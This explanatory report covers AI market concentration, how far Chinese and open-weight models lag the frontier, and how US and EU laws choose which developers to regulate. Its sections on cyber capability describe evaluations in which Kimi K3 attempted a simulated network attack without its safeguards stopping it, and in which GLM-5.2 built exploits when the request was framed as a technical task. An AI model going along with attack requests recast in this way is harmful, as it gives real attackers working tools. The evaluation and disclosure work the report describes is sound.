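Based on the same compute estimates, frontier AI development is highly concentrated if the market is defined as the five big American developers, but not if it includes everyone who runs AI chips. Revenue and benchmark leads are more concentrated than compute, while model releases are much less concentrated. A few of the industry's suppliers are near-monopolies.

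### Two measures of concentration

A concentration ratio is the combined market share of the largest few firms. It is easy to read, but it doesn't show how those firms divide their share. The three-firm ratio is 75% whether the top three hold 25% each or 73%, 1% and 1%.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) reflects the difference by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the squares. The first trio contributes 1,875 points and the second 5,331. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, so an HHI of 2,500 corresponds to four equal firms.

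US antitrust agencies treat a market with a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. They lowered this threshold from 2,500 when they issued their 2023 merger guidelines, which they still use. Brown (2026), in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*, reported that the Federal Trade Commission was relying on the guidelines for AI mergers, and Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) treated them as current in the third quarter of 2026.

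Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that each developer used in December 2025 give this result:

| Developer | Compute (H100e) | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceX's AI division (then xAI) | 615,000 | 10.0% | 101 |
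| Total | 6,127,000 | 100% | 2,219 |

The three-firm ratio is 74%, and the HHI is 2,219, well above the 1,800 threshold for a "highly concentrated" market. But five firms of equal size would score 2,000, the minimum for a five-firm market, so most of the score comes from the decision to count five companies. That minimum also means that errors in the compute estimates can't bring the score below the threshold. Within Epoch AI's ranges, the score could be anywhere from about 2,060, with the firms as equal as possible, to about 2,800, with them as unequal as possible.

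### The same chips in a larger market

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e of AI chips by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running, assuming a three-month delay between sale and operation. The five developers used 38% of that, and their contribution to a worldwide HHI is small:

10.9² + 9.9² + 7.4² + 6.2² + 3.8² ≈ 325

Other users would probably add only a little. Ten more companies with 6% each would bring the total to less than 700 points. If the delay was six months, only about 12 million H100e were running. The five would then have had 51% of that compute and contributed about 580 points, still less than a third of 1,800.

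Economists usually define a market as the set of products that buyers can substitute for each other. The worldwide figure includes chips that choose posts for Instagram, which a business can't use in place of a frontier model, so it is a poor guide to competition between models. The five-company figure also falls short because it leaves out Chinese developers, whose models some customers use as substitutes.

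The worldwide figure is more useful for judging who could join the frontier, because companies can reassign their chips from one job to another. Meta was doing this in late 2025, when it prioritized frontier AI over its other uses of compute. Epoch AI suggests that the rest of the world's compute may be used by smaller language model developers, companies that run open-weight models, and groups working on images, biology and robotics, among others. Some of these users could carry out a large training run, but most probably have too little compute in one place.

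### Revenue, usage and benchmark leads

Revenue is more concentrated than compute. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and by August 2026 Epoch AI showed Anthropic's revenue close to OpenAI's. If the two earned exactly the same amount, each would have 45% of this eight-company market, for an HHI of about 4,100. An unequal split between them would make the HHI higher. The calculation leaves out Google, Meta and SpaceX. If Google earned as much from its models as OpenAI or Anthropic, including it would lower the HHI to about 2,900.

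Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that concentration in the market for running language models has fallen steeply. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%. Du calls the latest figure "moderately concentrated", but that is true only under the old standard, which set the threshold for a highly concentrated market at 2,500. DeepSeek's 13% share is hard to reconcile with the small revenues of Chinese firms, so these shares may reflect usage more than revenue.

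Usage can look even less concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates an HHI of 1,149 from traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models from many companies. The largest provider had 19% in July 2026. But OpenRouter represents the whole market poorly, because its users are unusually willing to switch models and Chinese developers had about 66% of the activity there, far more than their share of the industry's revenue.

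Benchmark leads are at the other extreme. Developers set ten records on the Epoch Capabilities Index between January 2025 and August 2026, of which OpenAI had seven, Google two and Anthropic one:

70² + 20² + 10² = 5,400

Concentration is greater when measured by time in first place. Between September 2024 and September 2026, OpenAI led for about 85 of 103 weeks, Anthropic for 12 and Google for 6, which gives an HHI of about 7,000. Both calculations give the runner-up no credit, even when it is a fraction of a point behind. They show who reached each new level first, but they exaggerate how concentrated capability is.

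| What the shares measure | Companies included | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in use, December 2025 | Five American developers | 2,219 | 4.5 |
| Compute in use, December 2025 | All users worldwide | At least 325 | At most 31 |
| AI revenue, 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and six Chinese firms | At least 4,100 | At most 2.4 |
| Language model market, early 2026 | Providers in Du's data | 2,086 | 4.8 |
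| Usage, July 2026 | Providers on OpenRouter | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Frontier models released, 2025 | Developers in Akimitsu's sample | About 490 | 20 |
| Benchmark records, January 2025 to August 2026 | All developers on the index | 5,400 | 1.9 |

The low figure for models released comes from a sample of 164 "frontier" models in a single year, a much broader use of the word than usual. Like any count of releases, it also doesn't account for the models' quality.

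### Why a few companies pull ahead

According to Akimitsu, the most rigorous economic work on the subject is Korinek and Vipra's 2025 analysis. They find that the market for large general-purpose models has a structural tendency toward concentration, which they attribute to economies of scale and scope in compute, data and talent. Economies of scale mean that a larger company has lower costs per customer. Economies of scope mean that it can use the same resources for several products, as Google does by using its chips for search, advertising and Gemini.

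Anthropic's accounts for 2025 show how scale helps. According to figures collected by Epoch AI, the company spent $4.1 billion on training and research compute and kept about 40% of its revenue after paying to serve customers. To cover the training bill, it would have needed:

$4.1 billion ÷ 0.40 ≈ $10.3 billion in revenue

It actually earned about $4.5 billion, and investors covered the difference. A competitor with half as many customers would need to spend about as much on training to match the model, so its losses would be larger. Du finds some evidence that developers spread these costs over many users. A model that cost 1% more to train tended to be priced only 0.43% higher, although the comparison covers just 18 models and the result is borderline significant.

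Chips and buildings need far more capital. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data center at $38 billion, and OpenAI was already using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Even the richest companies are reaching the limits of their own cash. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that third-quarter capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations. Companies with enough money can't always get chips, either. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reported in May that American AI companies could not get enough of them.

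A successful developer can then buy more compute. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which better models attract customers, whose payments fund the next models, while the models also help with the research. Anthropic's revenue fits the first part of this account. Its annualized rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly near $45 billion by May. The loop mostly favors companies that already have a strong model over those that don't, but it doesn't protect the leader in particular, since Anthropic grew this way from well behind OpenAI.

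Money and compute attract talent. Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages when Meta was trying to catch up in 2025, and promised their lab "industry-leading levels of compute". Few employers could match both the pay and the compute. Anthropic and OpenAI can afford to compete for staff because they earn about $14 million and $6.5 million per employee, respectively, more than any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000.

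### Why most of the compute is in the United States

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Those two shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of almost 5,300 by country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the United States had around 75% of high-performance compute in 2025 and the European Union had less than 5%.

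They explain this mainly by speed. They modeled a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries and found that each year of delay in the United States costs about $550 million, or 5.5% of the project's value over its lifetime. Doubling the price of electricity there would cost $441 million. Chips make up most of the construction bill and cost about the same everywhere, so cheap land or labor makes little difference.

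A typical large data center project takes about 24 months in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. The United Arab Emirates is slightly faster than the United States, at 22 months, though that estimate doesn't include possible delays from the war with Iran. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall from second to fifth among the ten countries. The model depends on many contestable assumptions, but it suggests that the American lead in attracting new data centers could shrink fairly quickly, though the existing stock of chips would take longer to shift.

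The share of AI compute located in a country also differs from the share its companies own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, half the share located in China. Smuggling may explain part of the difference, because the ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by then, roughly a third of the country's total.

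### What works against concentration

Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Du compares GPT-3, which cost $60 per million input tokens in 2020, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a far better model that cost 10 cents in 2025.

This helps followers more than it helps new competitors at the frontier. In Du's data, prices for the cheapest class of models halved about every 13 months, but prices for flagship models showed almost no steady decline. A company can offer last year's capability for much less than the leaders spent on it, while the newest capability remains expensive. Cheap substitutes can still weaken the leaders by taking customers whose payments would have funded their next models.

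Renting compute also lowers the barrier to entry. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier while owning very few chips, so a newcomer doesn't need $38 billion to build a data center. But it does need a cloud company with spare chips, and the largest developers are taking much of the available supply, as Anthropic did when it rented all of Colossus 1. In a shortage, renting helps small companies less than it helps those that can already raise billions.

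### Could two companies use most of the world's compute?

In May 2026, Epoch AI gave an illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic use about 80% of the world's AI compute within five years. It starts with a combined share of 20%, the top of its estimate for the end of 2025. The two companies then quadruple their compute every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total triples. Their share therefore grows by a third each year:

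20% × (4/3)^5 ≈ 84%

It doubles to about 40% after two and a half years. Starting from 15%, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, it would reach 63% after five years.

Small changes in the assumed growth rates greatly change Anthropic and OpenAI's projected share of the world's computing power. More recent data in Epoch AI's *AI chips* show that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total grew at that rate and the two companies kept quadrupling their compute every year, their combined share would reach 80% in about three years. If they only tripled their compute every year, it would be about 50% after five years. Compute spending has recently grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, which suggests a result between these two.

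Epoch AI calls the calculation naive. Quadrupling every year for five years would mean a thousandfold increase, from about 3 million H100e to 3 billion. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Once the two companies had absorbed most of the available compute, that spending would have to more than double every year for them to keep quadrupling. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. Long-term contracts also tie up much of the compute that other companies use.

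How fast revenue grows also matters, because revenue pays for the chips. Epoch AI expects growth to slow as the companies approach hundreds of billions of dollars in annual sales. The top two's share therefore looks likely to rise over the next year or two, but 80% is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

### Chip makers and cloud companies

Akimitsu argues that the debate about concentration is looking in the wrong place. On this view, competition among developers is fairly healthy, and the serious concentration is among the companies that supply them:

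| Market | Largest suppliers | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | Top three have 63% | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | Top three have 74% | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest has about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors | TSMC has about 90% | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML has 100% | 10,000 |

The comparison with developers depends heavily on the OpenRouter figure. By revenue, the market OpenAI and Anthropic compete in is about as concentrated as the memory chip market. But packaging and chip-printing machines are more concentrated than developers on every measure above, so Akimitsu's point about those suppliers holds even when developers look more concentrated.

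The cloud figure covers all cloud computing. For AI chips, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about 25% and Meta about 11%. If the other three split the rest of that 71% equally, the five would contribute about 1,150 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, so ownership by company is less concentrated than the market for memory or packaging.

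Among chip designers, Nvidia supplies over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. That share alone adds at least 3,600 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration. Google's chips are becoming a serious alternative. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google chips equivalent to about 2 million Nvidia H100s, twice as much as in the previous quarter. This growth could reduce Nvidia's share, but the industry would still depend on TSMC for packaging.

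A supplier with that much power can raise prices or stop deliveries. Akimitsu shows that the effect of a price rise depends on the input's share of the product's cost. Gallium, a metal that comes almost entirely from China, makes up so little of a chip's cost that even a large price increase would barely matter, but losing the supply could stop production. Memory, by contrast, accounts for 63% of AI chip component costs, so a 10% increase in its price would add about 6% to the total component cost.

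The HHI also treats companies as independent. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to trace relationships among about 9,700 organizations, including loops in which companies are linked back to themselves through their partners. The map is most complete around large developers and omits private deals. Even the public deals show how closely the five developers are connected. Google competes with Anthropic and rents chips to it, while SpaceX rents chips to both. If TSMC's packaging plants stopped working, all five would soon have trouble getting new chips, no matter how evenly existing chips were divided among them.

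## How far behind are Chinese developers and open-weight models?

Chinese developers are probably six to nine months behind the American frontier in late 2026. Open-weight models are about as far behind, because most of the best ones come from China and the leading American models are closed. Estimates depend heavily on the choice of tests. For one DeepSeek model released in April 2026, the company's own results implied a lag of two months, while a US government lab measured eight.

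### The lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Every model that has led the ECI since 2023 is American. To measure the Chinese lag, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score on a given day and finds the last date when the top American model was no more than one point better. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 in September 2025. OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April, and no Chinese model had passed it by mid-December, when the lag was eight months. The lag averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025, was never less than four, and peaked at 14 in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4.

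Epoch AI finds a smaller gap between open-weight and closed models. It averaged three months up to October 2025, partly because Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 came within half a point of GPT-4o about ten weeks after GPT-4o was released. From January to May 2026, it averaged four months.

The 2026 figure relies on a lenient test. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model must score higher outright, the gap rises to six months. That is more consistent with the average gap of 8 index points, which equals six to seven months of progress at the usual rate. Even six months may be too low, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the index leaves out the closed developers' internal models.

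### What government testers found

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests of Chinese models. In November 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, but still behind the American leaders. CAISI (2026) then tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it eight months behind. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Questions public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
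|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | No | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (translating programs) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro came within 7 points of GPT-5.5 on the first two tests but trailed by more than 30 on the others. Training on leaked or similar questions could explain part of this, but not all of it, because the model also did badly on the hacking benchmark, which is public. DeepSeek's own report left out the three tests where the model was furthest behind.

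CAISI combines its results on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. The ECI supports CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag, since it gives DeepSeek V4 Pro the same score as GPT-5, which came out more than eight months earlier.

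The next leading Chinese model was closer to the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but it scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8.

CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China in AI, so its neutrality is open to question. But it chose its DeepSeek tests before seeing the results. For GLM-5.2, it reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores and used a prompt from Z.ai that raised the model's math results.

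### Why the gap looks smaller in Arena

Arena's public votes show a much closer contest. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives ratings of 1,503 for the top American model and 1,464 for the top Chinese one in March 2026. On Arena's scale, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Heffernan also cites a gap of "2.7%", the difference as a share of the rating, but this percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero.

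Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking in July. A week later, government testers found Kimi K3 far behind the best American models at hacking. Both results can be right, because most Arena visitors ask questions that any good model can answer, so their votes provide little evidence of how models perform on the hardest tasks.

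In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) suspected that Moonshot had tuned Kimi K3 to popular benchmarks and that this had somewhat weakened its performance elsewhere. Clark works for Anthropic, a competitor, but the pattern resembles CAISI's results for DeepSeek.

The lead may have grown since then. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index in November and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, and suggests the gap could reach nine months.

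### How much does distillation explain?

To distill a model, a developer sends it many prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer gets good training examples without having to work out how to produce them. The dispute is over Chinese developers doing this to American models without permission.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) accuses Chinese labs of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models. Several Chinese labs deny distilling American models, and China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the question, since it wants the government to restrict its Chinese competitors.

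The most specific estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. According to Heffernan, the institute calculated that America's roughly 16-fold advantage in training compute should produce a 13-month lead. The actual lead was about 6.5 months, and the institute attributed the difference to distillation.

This result depends on how quickly developers learn to do the same work with less compute:

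expected lead in months = 12 × log(16) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the expected lead is about 19 months. At the 60-fold rate that one LessWrong author proposed for developers catching up, the expected lead is 8 months. These rates would put distillation's effect at anywhere from under 2 months to 12, but that estimate also includes the effects of all Chinese developers' other advantages, such as published research, skilled staff and American chips in other countries. Distillation has probably helped, but this method can't show by how much.

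The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the model's weak hacking results. American developers block many hacking requests, so the outputs used to train another model would contain few good examples of hacking. But tuning a model to public benchmarks could produce the same weakness.

Better evidence may come soon. Anthropic strengthened its defenses against distillation in October 2026, so slower progress by Chinese developers would suggest that distillation had been helping them. But a shortage of chips could also slow them down. The US government has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in Asia, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips.

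### From a closed model to an open one

A safety rule that binds only the leading developers delays the spread of a dangerous capability by roughly the time other developers take to catch up. For hacking, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two open-weight models from 2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI measured a gap of six to seven months in October 2026, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model for cyber tasks.

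The ability to complete one simulated cyberattack spread faster than that, going from a closed model to a public download in roughly four months. The attack targets "The Last Ones", a simulated company network built by UK AISI. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's closed Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in results published in April 2026. In July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Moonshot had scheduled the weights for release on July 27, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that the release went ahead.

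Kimi K3 was much less reliable than the best closed models, which completed the attack in six or seven out of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, while they averaged between 28 and 29 steps. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, the best models gained full control of the target for about 20 of them, but Kimi K3 never did.

Low prices could partly make up for a low success rate. UK AISI estimated that one full attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though it gave no figure for Kimi K3. But the simulation has no active defenders, and repeated failures in a real network might raise an alarm.

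Moonshot can't recall Kimi K3 or monitor the copies, whereas Anthropic can add filters to Claude, ban a customer or withdraw a model. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, tested a copy the firm hosted itself and found the model particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack.

UK AISI reported on December 1 that GPT-6 Astra, a closed model released in September, beat a harder network called Zero Energy in every completed run. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, an open-weight model could do the same around March or April 2027. But UK AISI cautions that past lags don't show whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that closed models made in 2026.

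### Safety practices in China

Chinese developers publish little about dangerous capabilities. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Z.ai published no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking ability or safeguards.

GLM-5.2's safeguards are uneven. CAISI found that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused to build a working exploit when the request was framed as a technical task. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model refused none of the hacking or biology tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI.

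Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required companies to pass a security assessment before offering the public any generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The assessment mostly covers prohibited content. The World Internet Conference report, which Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance co-led, also calls for tests of dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance and a way to shut systems down. The report is advisory, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are not among its contributors.

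### Time to prepare, or a gap in oversight?

UK AISI sees the lag as time for defenders to fix weaknesses with the best closed models before attackers get similar tools. There is some evidence that this works. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, who had access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) judged that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos. More than a month after the release of its weights, Lambert saw little sign of new harm and argued that the world would have coped with an open-weight Mythos in April. After a wave of critical software flaws came to light in October, Lambert became more nervous but largely stood by the argument. Epoch AI's staff used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from any Firefox user who visited it. A few months' warning is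 therefore useful but may not be enough, even for software, which developers can patch. It would probably help less against biological threats, where defenses take longer to build.

The lag also shows why overseeing a few American companies is not enough. American rules could keep a dangerous capability behind filters at Anthropic and OpenAI, but a Chinese developer could publish the weights of a model with the same capability later that year. Governments can at least download such a model and test it without the developer's permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but by then everyone else can download it too.

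Competition with China also limits how far American developers are willing to slow down. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's argument that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their companies lead. That would allow a pause of six to nine months at most. The pause could be longer if Chinese developers depend on distilling American models, because it would then slow them too. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months, but when Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

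## How do laws decide which developers to oversee?

Most laws on frontier AI apply to a developer if it trained a model with more than a set amount of compute, and they add duties if the company earns or spends enough. These tests can miss developers with highly capable models or very large amounts of compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores about the same as GPT-5, but its training compute falls just under the European Union's threshold, which is a tenth of the American one. Meta had the equivalent of about a million H100 chips at the end of 2025, yet California's law would not cover it if none of its models had used more than 10^26 FLOP in training. The White House used no threshold in September 2026, when it had six companies sign a voluntary agreement.

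| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Compute test | Company test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 FLOP, or a decision by the European Commission | None |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 FLOP | More duties above $500 million in revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted | 10^26 FLOP | More duties above $500 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | 10^26 FLOP | More duties above $500 million |
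| Great American AI Act | Draft, since split into separate bills | 10^26 FLOP | At least $50 million; more duties above $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in a House committee | 10^26 FLOP | Three tiers, by revenue and AI spending |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | None | Six signatories |

### The European Union

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Caputo explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that a model can fall into this category because an evaluation shows "high impact capabilities" or because the Commission decides that it has them. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in the category, so a developer that disagrees has to argue that it doesn't.

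The provider must evaluate the model's risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. The Next Web reports that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act's wording would let the Commission designate a model of any size. Caputo expects the compute threshold to matter more than that wording suggests, because the Commission's AI Office has scarce resources and needs some cutoff to decide which models to examine. But the threshold may not fit reasoning models well. The Act counts the "cumulative compute" used for training, and it is hard to read that phrase as including the compute a model uses while answering a question.

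### Three states with one template

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely resemble it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In all three, a company becomes a "frontier developer" by training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, whatever its revenue. It must publish a transparency report when it releases such a model and tell the authorities about critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights. California allows 15 days for an incident report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

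Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as "large frontier developers" and must also publish a safety framework. The framework explains how the company looks for catastrophic risks, secures its models' weights and decides whether to use a model internally. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file ownership and business details with a state agency.

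Only Illinois requires outside audits. Its bill was still waiting for a signature in June 2026, but by July Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, counted it among the existing state laws. The audits had not started by then, and Bullock, who studies AI law, expects them to be weak because the companies pay the auditors and Illinois has no licensing system to stop auditors from competing to be lenient.

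The fines are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois up to $3 million for repeat violations. At its reported revenue rate in May 2026, Anthropic took in $3 million about every 35 minutes.

Utah nearly adopted the same two numbers. Its HB 286 cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "an unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

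### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Congress has not passed a frontier safety law. In June 2026, Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It kept the 10^26 test but exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less, even from the basic duties. Large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate model development for three years. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework so far, but harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws.

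The sponsors then broke the draft into separate bills for different committees, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on July 23. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of those below it:

| Tier | Revenue and AI development spending over 36 months | Added duties |
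|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Public safety framework, yearly audit, registration, reports on catastrophic risk from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Ongoing assessment by a licensed verification organization with access to unredacted records |

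The amounts are totals for three years and include affiliated companies, so they are easier to reach than they look. Anthropic's accounts show how quickly a leading developer gets to the top tier. It spent $4.1 billion on training and research compute in 2025. In the first half of 2026 its compute bill was $8.9 billion, of which at least 66% went to training, research and its staff's own use of Claude:

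$4.1 billion + 0.66 × $8.9 billion ≈ $10.0 billion

Some of the staff use may not count as development, but the calculation leaves out salaries and everything before 2025. Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill of nearly $10 billion removes most of the remaining doubt.

This spending matters only if the company has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by moving compute from pretraining to later stages.

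The bill would let a new Commerce Department official raise the thresholds but not lower them. The official would have to consider gains in efficiency, but those gains are mostly a reason to lower the compute threshold, since they let developers match older models with less compute. Raising it makes sense only if the aim is to oversee the newest frontier models and stop overseeing models with older capabilities.

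The bill's strongest power would apply even to companies in the lowest tier. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding.

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting duties on developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on November 19 Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws survive, but had not released the full text ten days later. If the bill does not pass before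 the new Congress begins in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

### Naming the companies

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no numerical test for which developers it covers. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and the chip maker Nvidia signed the accord on September 29, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks. Each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team to test the controls, an outside auditor to test them again, and an independent board committee to oversee all of this.

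The companies agreed to the first deadlines in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By December 31, 2026, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

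Nothing fixes when the auditors must finish their work. The Accord has no legal penalties either, although Trump called it morally binding.

Naming companies has advantages. Nobody has to estimate FLOP, and a signatory can't avoid its commitments by keeping its models small. The controls also apply during training, before a model reaches the public.

But the list includes only companies that were willing to sign. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. No Chinese developer is on the list, and a new company would not be added automatically. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, cites reports that Meta's chief executive drafted the text, so one of the companies may have written the terms.

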